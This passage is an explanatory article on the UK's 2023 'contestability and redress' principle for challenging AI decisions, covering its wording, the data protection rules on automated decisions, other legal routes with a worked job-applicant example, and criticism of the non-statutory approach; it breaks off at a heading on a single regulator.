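# "Contestability and redress": the UK's 2023 principle for challenging AI decisions

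## What the principle says and where it came from

Contestability and redress is the last of five principles that the UK government set out in 2023 to guide the use of artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them. Typical cases are credit scores, insurance offers and the sifting of job applications, where software may make an important decision about someone who never deals with a human. The principle comes from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of policy) that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. The government planned for existing regulators, such as those for data protection, financial services and medicines, to apply the principles to AI within their remits, and proposed no AI Act or AI regulator.

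Contestability means being able to challenge an AI decision or outcome and have someone reconsider it. Redress is a remedy for harm, such as a corrected decision, an apology or compensation. A person can get one without the other. One of the fictional companies in the white paper, Good AI Recruitment Limited, uses software to shortlist job candidates. Suppose the software wrongly rejects a candidate. She complains, and a recruiter rereads her application and agrees that she belonged on the shortlist. She has successfully contested the decision, but someone else already has the job and she gets nothing for the loss. Alternatively, the company might give her redress by paying her to settle a discrimination complaint, but leave the rejection in place.

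The white paper's section of defined terms includes neither "contestability" nor "redress", so their meanings have to be inferred from how the government used them. It used "redress" to mean a remedy. For example, it said that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, may provide redress, and that a patient who follows bad advice from an automated triage system may struggle to obtain it if nobody knows who is liable. It used "contest" to mean making the objection. The distinction matters because the principle covers the two unequally. Its main sentence is only about contesting. Redress appears in the title, in an instruction to regulators to clarify existing routes, and in a sentence ruling out new ones.

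### The text, clause by clause

Users, "impacted third parties" and "actors in the AI life cycle" may all contest AI decisions. The white paper defines a user as any person or organisation that uses an AI product, and an impacted third party as a person or company affected by a system it neither uses nor supplies. In the recruitment example, the company is therefore the user and the rejected candidate is a third party. The life cycle runs from a system's design to its retirement, so the last group includes both developers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system on or for people). An employer that bought faulty screening software, for example, may want to challenge its results with the firm that built it. *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), the UK government's guidance for regulators, expressly includes challenges by deployers against developers.

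These people may contest "an AI decision or outcome", and "outcome" is the broader term. For example, a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice has made no decision about her, but the advice is an outcome. The decision or outcome must be harmful or create a "material risk of harm", so people can contest it before any harm occurs. A few lines later, in the rationale for the principle, the government left out risk and wrote that people should be able to contest outcomes when they have suffered harm or a violation of their existing rights. It also did not explain how large a risk must be to count as material. A wrong decision that causes no harm or risk of harm seems to fall outside both versions unless it infringes a right.

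The main sentence of the principle begins with "where appropriate", and the phrase appears again in the description of the regulators' task. The white paper gives no test for what counts as appropriate. The phrase most likely reflects the government's general approach, which was to regulate uses of AI according to the outcomes they might produce. The white paper compared a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop with a similar one used in medical diagnosis, and it would be odd to require an appeals process for the first. But the phrase would also let a regulator conclude that a whole class of decisions need not be open to challenge, and the text would give a person harmed by one of those decisions no basis for disputing that conclusion.

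The rest is about regulators, who should clarify existing routes to contestability and redress and take proportionate measures to make AI outcomes contestable. They should also encourage the organisations they regulate to offer clear and accessible routes, "including informal channels", which presumably means things like a complaints desk with the authority to reconsider a decision. An annex gives regulators the more concrete task of providing guidance on where to direct a complaint or dispute.

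The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, thought regulators were the wrong bodies to do this work. In *The Information Commissioner’s response to the Government’s AI White Paper* (2023), it said that organisations using AI, which have oversight of their own systems, are normally expected to explain the routes for challenging outcomes and make contesting possible. It asked whether the regulators' role might be better described as making people more aware of their rights, a much smaller task than ensuring that outcomes are contestable. The UK government's 2024 guidance was close to the ICO's view, saying that contestability was "ultimately the responsibility of AI developers and deployers" and that regulators could promote it.

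Under the principle's final sentence, the UK's initial approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage". The phrase "should be able to contest" therefore gave nobody an entitlement; it described something the government wanted regulators to bring about with the tools they had. Regulators could make existing legal routes easier to find. The ICO's *The Information Commissioner’s response to DCMS’s AI Regulation Policy Paper* (2022) had cited one such route, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, which covers solely automated decisions (those without meaningful human involvement). If the law offered no route, a regulator could only encourage organisations to hear complaints voluntarily, unless it already had powers to require more. The words "initial" and "at this stage" left room for something stronger later, and the government asked in the accompanying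 consultation whether current routes were adequate.

### Why it depends on transparency

The other four principles are these:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and organisations should keep checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses an AI system, and to understand how it reaches its results.
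- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair results in markets.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the AI they supply or use, and it should be clear who answers for what.

Contestability depends on transparency more than on any of the other principles. To challenge a decision, the rejected candidate first has to know that software played a part in it. She also needs some idea of the grounds and has to know whom to approach. In the white paper's annex, the government called transparency and explainability "pre-conditions of effective redress and contestability". The 2024 guidance includes a question for regulators about whether affected people have the information they need, such as whether an AI system informed the decision.

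The difficulty goes back to the two characteristics the government used to define AI, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity means that a system learns patterns from data that humans often cannot discern, which makes its results hard to explain. This mostly hinders contesting, because someone who can't learn the reason for a decision will have trouble showing that the reason was bad. Autonomy means that some systems can act without a human's express intent or ongoing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. This is more of a problem for redress, because people usually can't get compensation unless someone is liable.

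Transparency is also qualified, since it need only be "appropriate", in proportion to the risk. The government conceded that it is not always possible to explain an AI system's logic intelligibly, but maintained that in many settings this poses no substantial risk and that an AI decision may be no harder to explain than a human one. The comparison is reasonable, since a loan officer's hunch is not very transparent either. But all these allowances also limit contestability, because a regulator that accepts little disclosure will get few challenges, whether or not it intends to.

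### From the OECD to the white paper

The government presented its principles as building on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, also has five principles, but none is about redress. The ability to challenge an outcome is the last item under the principle of transparency and explainability. Under that item, organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system should give "those adversely affected" plain information about the factors and logic behind a result, so that they can dispute it. The OECD revised the wording in 2024 but kept the item in the same place.

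British officials thus turned a sub-clause into a principle, which gave it more prominence. But the OECD text specifies what a challenger should know, while the UK text on contestability only reminds readers that transparency and explainability are "relevant". The UK government also addressed its principle to regulators rather than to the organisations that build and run AI, which were the OECD's audience.

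The first British version of the principle appeared in July 2022 in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, a policy paper from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The paper listed six principles, the last of which was "Clarify routes to redress or contestability". More than 130 individuals and organisations responded. The government then merged the safety and security principles, leaving five, and refined all the definitions.

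| | DCMS, July 2022 | UK government, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main statement | Using AI should not take away an ability to contest | Those listed should be able to contest |
| Who | An affected individual or group | Users, impacted third parties, actors in the AI life cycle |
| Threshold | No harm threshold | Harm, or a material risk of it |
| Qualifier | Context and proportionality | "Where appropriate" |
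| Regulators' task | Proportionate measures, in "relevant regulated situations" | Proportionate measures, plus clarifying existing routes and encouraging accessible ones |

The 2023 wording is stronger in some places. It covers organisations as well as people, includes harms that have not happened yet, and adds the material on informal channels. The change in the main statement is harder to judge. The idea in 2022 was that AI should leave people no worse off, so someone who could contest a decision made by a human should still be able to contest it when software makes it. That is modest, but anyone could test it by comparing people's position before and after the AI arrived. The 2023 version is more ambitious but has no such baseline. It also adds a harm threshold and drops the mention of groups, which might have mattered to people with a shared complaint about one system.

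The position on rights changed little. DCMS had already written that its principles were not meant "to create an extensive new framework of rights for individuals". The white paper's sentence on rights is blunter and is part of the principle itself.

### Non-statutory status and the proposed duty

All five principles were non-statutory. The government issued them as policy, without an Act of Parliament, so nobody could enforce them in court. The rejected candidate could not use the contestability principle to sue the recruitment company or to compel a regulator to take up her case. She would have needed another law to do either. Regulators were to apply the principles at their own discretion, with their existing powers and resources.

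Ministers argued that rigid new requirements might hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. Industry strongly supported starting this way, but some businesses and regulators wanted the government to go further. Some regulators also worried that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles. A regulator can act only within the functions Parliament has given it, and a white paper doesn't add to those functions.

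In response, the government expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, after an initial period and "when parliamentary time allows". Regulators would have had to take the principles into account and be able to show that they had. This would have dealt with the worry about mandates. A regulator that had never considered how people might challenge AI decisions in its sector would have been in breach.

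The duty would not have required any particular result. The government said explicitly that a regulator could have due regard to a principle, use its expert judgement, and decide that its sector needed no action. A regulator could therefore have satisfied the duty by reviewing how people in its field complain about AI decisions, concluding that the ordinary complaints process was good enough, and recording its reasons, even if the people complaining thought the process useless. The duty would also have bound only regulators. A company or public body using AI would have owed nothing new to the people it made decisions about, and the sentence about no new rights could have stayed unchanged.

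The UK government would not introduce even this duty if monitoring suggested that the principles were working without it. It accepted that wider changes to the law might be necessary if existing legal requirements stopped regulators from applying a principle. In its February 2024 response to the consultation, which had the same title as the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government kept the principles non-statutory and said it would keep that decision under review.

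## The case for relying on existing law and regulators

People could already challenge many AI decisions in 2023, because most of the relevant law applies regardless of how an organisation reaches a decision. An employer may not discriminate against a job applicant, whether a manager or a program screens the applications. The UK government counted this "technology-neutral" law among the country's strengths and proposed to build on it. Such law also helps claimants, because a right that covered only AI decisions would depend on a definition of AI, and an organisation could argue that its scoring software fell outside it.

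### The government's argument

The harm an AI system can do depends on where people use it. The government's example was critical infrastructure. A blanket law might label the whole sector high-risk, even though an AI system there may only spot superficial scratches on machinery. The right way to challenge a decision also depends on the setting. Someone refused a loan may need the lender to correct a wrong income figure, while a patient with a doubtful diagnosis needs another doctor to look at the scan this week. A single statutory appeals procedure would probably suit neither.

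Sector regulators know the settings where AI is used, and some had started work on it before the white paper. The medicines regulator published a roadmap in 2022 on the requirements for AI in medical devices. Sector regulators also have inspectors and investigation procedures, and the government wanted them to fit the principles into these existing arrangements. A new cross-sector AI regulator would have had to build up the same knowledge, and its remit would have overlapped with those of existing regulators. The government predicted that this would cause confusion and conflict between them.

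That prediction is plausible, but the existing arrangement was also confusing. The government itself called it a "complex patchwork". In another of the white paper's fictional cases, an insurer delays an AI pricing product because it cannot work out how to comply with data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law together. The white paper proposed joint guidance from regulators, with a central government team to coordinate them and look for gaps. This might well help the insurer, but a customer who thinks her premium is wrong has to deal with the same patchwork, usually without expert help.

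The case against early legislation was that legal definitions of a fast-moving technology go out of date, and that complex rules burden small firms most, which make up the vast majority of digital technology businesses. Regulators also told the government that a risk assessment should include the harm of failing to use AI, for example in healthcare. Where existing law plainly did not fit, the government preferred targeted changes to the law. Self-driving vehicles were the obvious case, because road safety law relied on licensing human drivers, and Parliament later passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

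In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the UK government listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the approach, along with start-ups and many leading voices in academia and civil society. The companies' support is decent evidence that the approach was cheap to comply with. It is much weaker evidence that people harmed by AI could get a remedy, because some of their complaints would be against these companies.

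The response also argued against legislating yet, because acting before anyone properly understood the risks would deprive the UK of some of the benefits of AI and leave it unable to adapt quickly to new dangers. Ministers accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but the only ones they sketched would make the few developers of highly capable general-purpose systems accountable for safety. Those measures would have done little for someone turned down by a lender's scoring software.

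### What the government asked of regulators

Alongside the response, the government published guidance to help regulators apply the principles, and it set aside £10 million to build their AI expertise. It also asked several of them to publish their strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024.

On contestability and redress, the regulators mostly pointed to existing rules and rights. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, cited its rules on handling complaints and customers' access to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ICO said the white paper's principles largely matched the data protection principles it already enforced, and it relied on people's rights over their personal data. Both answers fit the instruction to clarify existing routes. They also mean that the principle offered about as much protection in each sector as the existing law did.

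### Data protection and automated decisions

Data protection law is the only main route with rules written specifically for automated decisions. It binds any organisation, public or private, that determines why and how to use someone's personal data (a "controller"). In 2023 the rules were in Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the old text, which gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The right did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, domestic law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. An organisation relying on contract or consent still had to let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

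The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, passed under the Labour government, replaced this with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. They are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the old article still governs a decision made in January 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. Refusing someone a state benefit has a legal effect. Leaving someone off a shortlist does not change her legal position, so it counts only if its effect is similarly significant. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which is harder to judge. A recruiter who approves 400 rejections with one click is hardly involved in a meaningful way. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how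 far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) reports that spot checks are not enough under the ICO's draft guidance. An organisation whose staff are meaningfully involved owes none of the Article 22C safeguards, even if they gave the software's score a lot of weight.

When a solely automated, significant decision uses personal data, Article 22C requires the controller to have safeguards that:

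- give the person information about such decisions taken about her
- enable her to make representations about them
- enable her to obtain human intervention from the controller
- enable her to contest them.

Article 22C is very close to the contestability half of the white paper's principle, and it is enforceable. But it gives people only a right to a process, without requiring any particular result. It sets no deadline for the human review and does not say how senior or independent the reviewer must be. Ministers can add such detail by regulations if both Houses of Parliament approve, but cannot use that power to amend Article 22C itself.

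The Act relaxed the general ban. An organisation no longer has to fit an ordinary decision into one of the three exceptions. It can rely on any lawful ground for using personal data except "recognised legitimate interests", which covers a set list of purposes such as preventing crime. The old approach still applies to sensitive information, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. A solely automated decision that uses such information must either have the person's explicit consent, or meet a test of substantial public interest and be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

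Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government's description of the result as a "more permissive framework". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Both descriptions are fair. The change removes the stronger of two objections open to the person affected, that the company should never have left the decision to software. She can now usually argue only that a human should look at it again, so contesting the decision has become her main protection instead of a fallback.

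The police and other law enforcement bodies have a parallel set of rules with more exemptions. They can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, provided that a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The intelligence services have a looser test, under which the rules on automation do not apply if the process gives a human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome.

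In mid-November 2026, the ICO's final guidance on automated decisions and the statutory code of practice due to follow it were still forthcoming, according to ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. The detailed part of that draft, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, has a new section on safeguards and people's rights. In its publication plan, *Technology*, the ICO scheduled the final version for winter 2026. The regulations requiring the ICO to write the code, which will cover AI and automated decisions, came into force on 12 May 2026, as reported in Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). The code should carry more weight than guidance because the ICO will take it into account when enforcing the law, as Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until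 November 20 to submit evidence*. The evidence firms submit on AI agents, which act on people's behalf with little supervision, will feed into the code.

During this work, on 30 September 2026, a new body called the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions and existing powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It still uses the initials ICO. It can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on automated decisions, but none of that money goes to the person who complained.

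### The other routes

| Route | Who can use it | Against whom | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses | The controller | Human review, corrected data, compensation from a court |
| Equality Act 2010 | People who suffer unlawful discrimination, for example over sex, race or disability | Employers, service providers, public bodies | Compensation, a declaration of their rights |
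| Financial Ombudsman Service | Consumers and small businesses | Financial firms | Compensation, an instruction to put things right |
| Consumer law | Consumers with a contract | The trader | Repair, replacement, a repeated service, money back |
| Judicial review | People with a sufficient interest in the decision | Public bodies | An order cancelling the decision |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Victims of a rights violation | Public bodies | A declaration or order, sometimes damages |

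The Equality Act is useful in AI cases because a claimant does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. If a scoring rule puts women at a particular disadvantage, it is unlawful unless the organisation can justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Public bodies must also consider equality in their work, including their use of AI. But the Act does not help people whom software has treated badly for reasons unrelated to a protected characteristic, so an arbitrary rejection can be lawful under it.

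The Financial Ombudsman Service comes closest to what the white paper seems to have wanted from redress. It is free for consumers and decides complaints by what is fair and reasonable, so a customer need not prove in court that a bank broke a particular law. The customer complains first to the bank, which generally has eight weeks to answer. The customer then has six months from the bank's final response to go to the Ombudsman, whose decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. For complaints that reached it in the year from April 2025 about events since April 2019, the Ombudsman could award up to £445,000, and the limit rises with inflation each April. Few other sectors where AI makes decisions about people have anything as convenient, and recruitment does not.

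Consumer law offers less complete protection. It requires goods to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described, which would help someone who buys a faulty AI product. It does much less for someone assessed by an organisation's AI, because that person has usually bought nothing from the organisation. The white paper acknowledged that it was not yet clear whether consumer law would give the right level of protection for products and services that include AI, or whether tort law would fill the gap.

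People can use judicial review to challenge a public body's entire system as well as a single decision. In 2020 Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, persuaded the Court of Appeal that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. The case is good evidence for the government's view that existing law can handle new technology. But judicial review is expensive, and in England and Wales a claimant must generally file promptly, and within three months at the latest. The court considers whether the body acted lawfully, so a body that loses may make the same decision again by lawful means. A claimant under the Human Rights Act normally has one year to file and must show a violation of a specific right, such as the right to private life.

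### A rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job with a retailer through Good AI Recruitment Limited, the white paper's fictional recruitment company. On 1 December 2026 the company's software rejects her without anyone having read her application.

She first has to find out what happened. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) reports that recruiters must tell candidates how to challenge an automated decision and ask for human review. The rejection email should therefore help her, but the company may not realise that the rules apply. The ICO spoke to about 30 employers for its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*. Its key finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, was that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions".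 The sample was small and the finding hedged, but the ICO was worried enough to order some employers to fix their practices, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), and 16 companies acted on its recommendations. If the email doesn't tell her what happened, the applicant can ask for a copy of her data and an explanation of the automated decision. The company normally has a month to reply, which gives it until the start of January.

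The reply confirms that software alone rejected her, so the decision was solely automated. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls CV screening a "textbook example". Losing the chance of a job is very likely a significant effect too. She can therefore explain why the software was wrong, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the rejection. She can take this to whichever company is the controller, and both may be. Buying in the service does not exempt the retailer, because Article 22C also covers decisions taken on a controller's behalf. If her form included health information, she can also ask what allowed the company to use it in a solely automated decision.

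A recruiter now reads her application and may put her on the shortlist. If the recruiter agrees with the software instead, the retailer has probably done what Article 22C requires. The retailer may also have filled the post by then, and the article does not require it to hold a vacancy open.

If the company ignores her, she can use the statutory complaints procedure that began on 19 June 2026, which Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026) lists among the reforms. The company must acknowledge her complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay. After that she can go to the ICO, though Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that it has been threatened with legal action over its handling of complaints. The ICO can order the company to comply but cannot award her compensation. She has to sue for that, and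 show that a breach of data protection law caused her financial loss or distress. The financial loss is hard to calculate because she might not have got the job anyway.

A discrimination claim could be worth more. Suppose the software marks down gaps in employment, and hers came from two years at home with a baby. Women are more likely than men to have such gaps, so this could be indirect sex discrimination. She would need evidence of how the software treats women as a group, which her own file won't show. If she can establish enough facts to suggest discrimination, the other side must disprove it. An employment tribunal can award compensation without a statutory cap, including for injury to feelings, but it cannot make the retailer hire her.

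The traditional time limit for that claim is three months from the rejection, which expires on 28 February 2027. Before then she must contact Acas, the conciliation service, and doing so pauses the time limit. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six months, but an applicant who is unsure whether the longer limit covers her should work to the shorter one. Time keeps running while she requests her data and complains to the company. If she waits a month for the data and another 30 days for the company to acknowledge her complaint, it will be early February, and she may still not know how the software treated other women.

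## The case that the principle is too weak

The rejected applicant may get no redress even though data protection law and equality law both support her case. Critics of the white paper expect many cases like hers, but they disagree about what should change.

Some would keep the principle and bind regulators to it by law, which was the aim of the proposed duty to have due regard. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also wanted an AI law. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* describes that law as "modest", because it would mainly have put the government's own principles into legislation. A law like this would make regulators consider contestability but would give the applicant no new claim against the retailer.

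Other critics want a means of redress that people can use themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies data and AI, reviewed the government's plans in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) and recommended new legal rights, where necessary, so that people affected by AI could get adequate redress. It also suggested an AI ombudsman, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, combined the two approaches in a private member's bill of November 2023, which he defends in *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (2025). The bill would create an AI Authority that must have regard to the same five principles.

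An ombudsman settles one person's complaint and can usually award compensation, while a regulator supervises organisations and can act when nobody has complained. The applicant would probably get more from an ombudsman. But if the software has also wrongly rejected 300 other women who have no idea why, a regulator is more likely to find out.

### What the government's consultation found

In its consultation on the white paper, the UK government asked whether current routes to contest AI-related harms, or get redress for them, were adequate. In its February 2024 response, it reported that a substantial majority of those who answered the question thought they were not. Respondents said that harms from AI can be hard to identify and that the cost of litigation often stops people from seeking redress.

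The government had 359 written submissions after removing duplicates and blanks. Businesses, trade associations and trade unions made up the largest group of respondents, followed by individuals and then by universities, research groups and think tanks. The AI, digital and technology industry sent more responses than any other sector. The government warned that the sample might not represent public opinion and noted that many responses from the creative industries were identical or very similar and mostly about copyright. Still, the range of respondents makes it hard to dismiss the result as the view of a few campaign groups. It is less clear whether employers shared that view, because the government counted them together with the unions.

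Respondents agreed much less on the remedy. Many, though under half, wanted the government to clarify legal rights and responsibilities, often through guidance from regulators. Only "some", which the government defined as between a tenth and a fifth, called for a central mechanism such as an AI ombudsman. Most agreed that a duty to have due regard would strengthen regulators' mandates, and over half thought that the five principles would cover the main risks if regulators implemented them effectively. The consultation is therefore good evidence that people found the existing routes inadequate, but weak evidence that they wanted a new institution.

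The government did not dispute the answer on redress. It replied that regulators were already applying the principle and that its continuing work on liability included analysing which redress mechanisms existed.

### Can people find out that AI was involved?

The JCHR opened its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It concluded that people often do not know that AI is affecting them, and that even those who do may be unable to find out why a system produced its result.

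At roundtables during the 2023 consultation, some regulators told the government that meaningful transparency and contestability might require it to mandate disclosure by developers and deployers at set points. This was awkward for the government, which was relying on those regulators to make AI decisions contestable with their existing powers.

The government's most concrete answer was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a format in which public bodies publish details of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. It made the standard compulsory for central government departments and planned to extend it across the public sector. The records may help journalists and researchers, but they describe tools, not individual decisions. A benefit claimant could learn from one that the department handling her claim uses software to look for fraud, but not whether the software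 had flagged her. The standard also does nothing for people dealing with private companies.

Three regulators discussed transparency with the JCHR on 4 February 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Juliet Campbell, an MP on the committee, asked William Malcolm of the ICO whether a public authority could satisfy the law simply by publishing one of these records. Malcolm answered that the ICO uses and endorses the standard, but he did not say whether publishing a record would be enough. More generally, he thought that UK law sets the right standard for transparency and that companies need to do more to meet it.

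If he is right, the problem is compliance. The ICO's recruitment research partly supports him, since Keystone Law (2026) reports that employers did not realise they were making automated decisions.

But the same finding also supports a simpler rule. At present the specific safeguards apply only if a decision is both solely automated and significant, and employers evidently struggle to apply that test. The JCHR recommended that anyone deploying an AI system with significant effects on people should have to disclose its use, with a "full and comprehensible explanation" of what it is for, as quoted in Rijo (2026), *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. An employer should find it easier to recognise that it uses AI than to judge how meaningfully its recruiters take part. Some respondents to the 2023 consultation objected that labelling AI would be disproportionately burdensome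 or insufficient. Limiting disclosure to systems with significant effects, as the JCHR recommended, answers much of the first objection but not the second, because a candidate who learns that software screened her application may still not know what to do about it.

### Can people use the routes that exist?

The Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned AWO, a data rights agency, to analyse how well existing law protects people. AWO found that in areas without a dedicated regulator, data protection and equality law often neither prevent harm nor give victims a workable remedy, according to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Enforcement was the weak point because people frequently had to go to court, which is slow and expensive. Based on this analysis, the institute warned that the safeguards on automated decisions might not sufficiently protect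 people in everyday situations such as applying for a loan.

A loan applicant is better placed than most, because she can take a complaint about a lender to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. If even her protection is doubtful, a job applicant's is worse. However, AWO's work was legal analysis, which can identify where claimants are likely to get stuck but can't measure how many do.

AWO and the institute published another study in December 2025, on advanced AI assistants such as chatbots that can carry out tasks for their users. They found that the law in England and Wales gives "no meaningful protection" against the harms these assistants cause, as reported in MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). That sounds too sweeping, since a business that sells a defective product still has duties under consumer law. But the law does leave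 a gap, because bad advice from a chatbot is usually not a decision that anyone could contest under Article 22C. The white paper's principle would cover the advice as an "outcome", but nobody can enforce that principle.

#### When a human is nominally involved

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London Councils, explains that human review has two roles in data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law may also require an organisation to provide it. This gives organisations an odd incentive to involve a human, because an employer that puts a recruiter between the software and the candidate may no longer owe the candidate the right to contest the decision.

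That is reasonable if the recruiter really considers the application, but the candidate cannot tell whether he does. The employer holds the evidence, such as how long the recruiter spent on each application and how often he disagreed with the software, and has little reason to volunteer it.

In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the JCHR said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement. It called for clearer law and stronger UK GDPR rules against the misuse of automated decisions. A defender of the present law can fairly reply that it already contains this rule, so an employer whose recruiter simply approves automated decisions must still provide the safeguards. Malcolm told the committee that the forthcoming code on AI and automated decisions would set out practical safeguards for different contexts. The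 JCHR and the government are therefore closer on the principle than they appear, but they differ over whether guidance will be enough to stop employers from claiming human involvement that barely exists.

#### When developers pass on liability

The JCHR also found that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. For example, a software supplier might sell a screening tool under a contract that makes the employer responsible for any discrimination claims.

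The applicant might not care at first, because she would probably claim against the employer anyway, but she would care if the employer could not explain how the software worked or could not pay. If the employer bears the cost of every claim, the supplier also has less reason to repair the fault and can go on selling the same product to others.

The government had already conceded part of this in 2024, when it acknowledged that many regulators can struggle to enforce existing law against the developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, and that existing rules were unlikely to affect those companies enough to reduce the risk sufficiently. Malcolm said that with AI agents, it is often hard to see where in the supply chain a decision happens, or even whether it happens in the UK.

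To deal with this, the JCHR proposed that every organisation in the supply chain should have a legal duty of due diligence, meaning it must carry out the checks needed to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. The duty would be heavier for organisations with more control over the system and for more serious risks. This would give the developer some responsibility, but a person who had been harmed would still need a way to make a claim.

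### Can regulators enforce the principle?

The white paper depended on regulators, but large parts of the economy have no regulator supervising how organisations use AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed recruitment and employment, benefits administration, tax fraud detection and retail as examples, and described the regulators in education and policing as an uneven network. Finance and pharmaceuticals were much better covered.

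The ICO would dispute the word "unregulated", since it can act wherever an organisation uses personal data. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the JCHR that he could not immediately think of anything outside all three regulators' remits, although some AI chatbots and image generators were at or beyond the edge of Ofcom's. Recruitment has no specialist regulator that routinely inspects employers' hiring systems, and the ICO has to choose which employers to look at from across the whole economy.

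Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), gave social security as an example of a less well regulated area. She said that HM Revenue and Customs had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, and that in 63% of those cases the claimants had not permanently left. Some might have come home across the land border from Ireland, and some might never have taken their flight. The errors she described were in the travel data, so a right that applied only to faulty AI might not have covered them. The example supports the government's preference for technology-neutral law, and it also shows that one mistake can harm many people before anyone stops it.

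Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, has criticised the government's approach to public bodies. Where no regulator supervises a public body's use of AI, much depends on the contract under which the body buys the system. He argues that public buyers make poor regulators, because they often lack technical skills and their own organisation wants the system to go ahead. He favours an independent authority for AI in the public sector. Public bodies do face judicial review and human rights claims, which private companies mostly escape, but these normally come after the harm has happened.

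#### Powers, money and expertise

The Commons science committee said in its 2024 report, *Governance of AI*, that regulators' ability to put the principles into practice would depend on their powers, coordination and resourcing. The regulators who appeared before the JCHR in 2026 were fairly content with their powers. Malcolm said the ICO could intervene where it needed to, and was about to gain powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. Stephenson said the EHRC could investigate the data behind a system that seemed to discriminate. But neither body can refuse approval for an AI product before its release. Organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it cannot veto them.

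Money was a bigger problem, at least for the EHRC. It has the most responsibility for discrimination of any regulator, but its funding left it among the least able to investigate it. Its budget was £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to perform its statutory functions, and was still £17.1 million in February 2026. Stephenson called this a 35% cut over ten years, presumably after inflation, and expected only a small increase for the coming year. The government had promised to talk to regulators about their AI capacity before its spending review, but she said it never did so with the EHRC. Ofcom, by contrast, had about 100 technology experts, including around 60 in AI and machine learning.

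More money does not guarantee results either. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the government, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about AI risks in finance, according to Mondaq's *The UK Treasury Committee disagrees with regulators' approach to artificial intelligence*. Finance has well-funded regulators and a free ombudsman, so the white paper's approach should have worked best there.

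#### A single regulator

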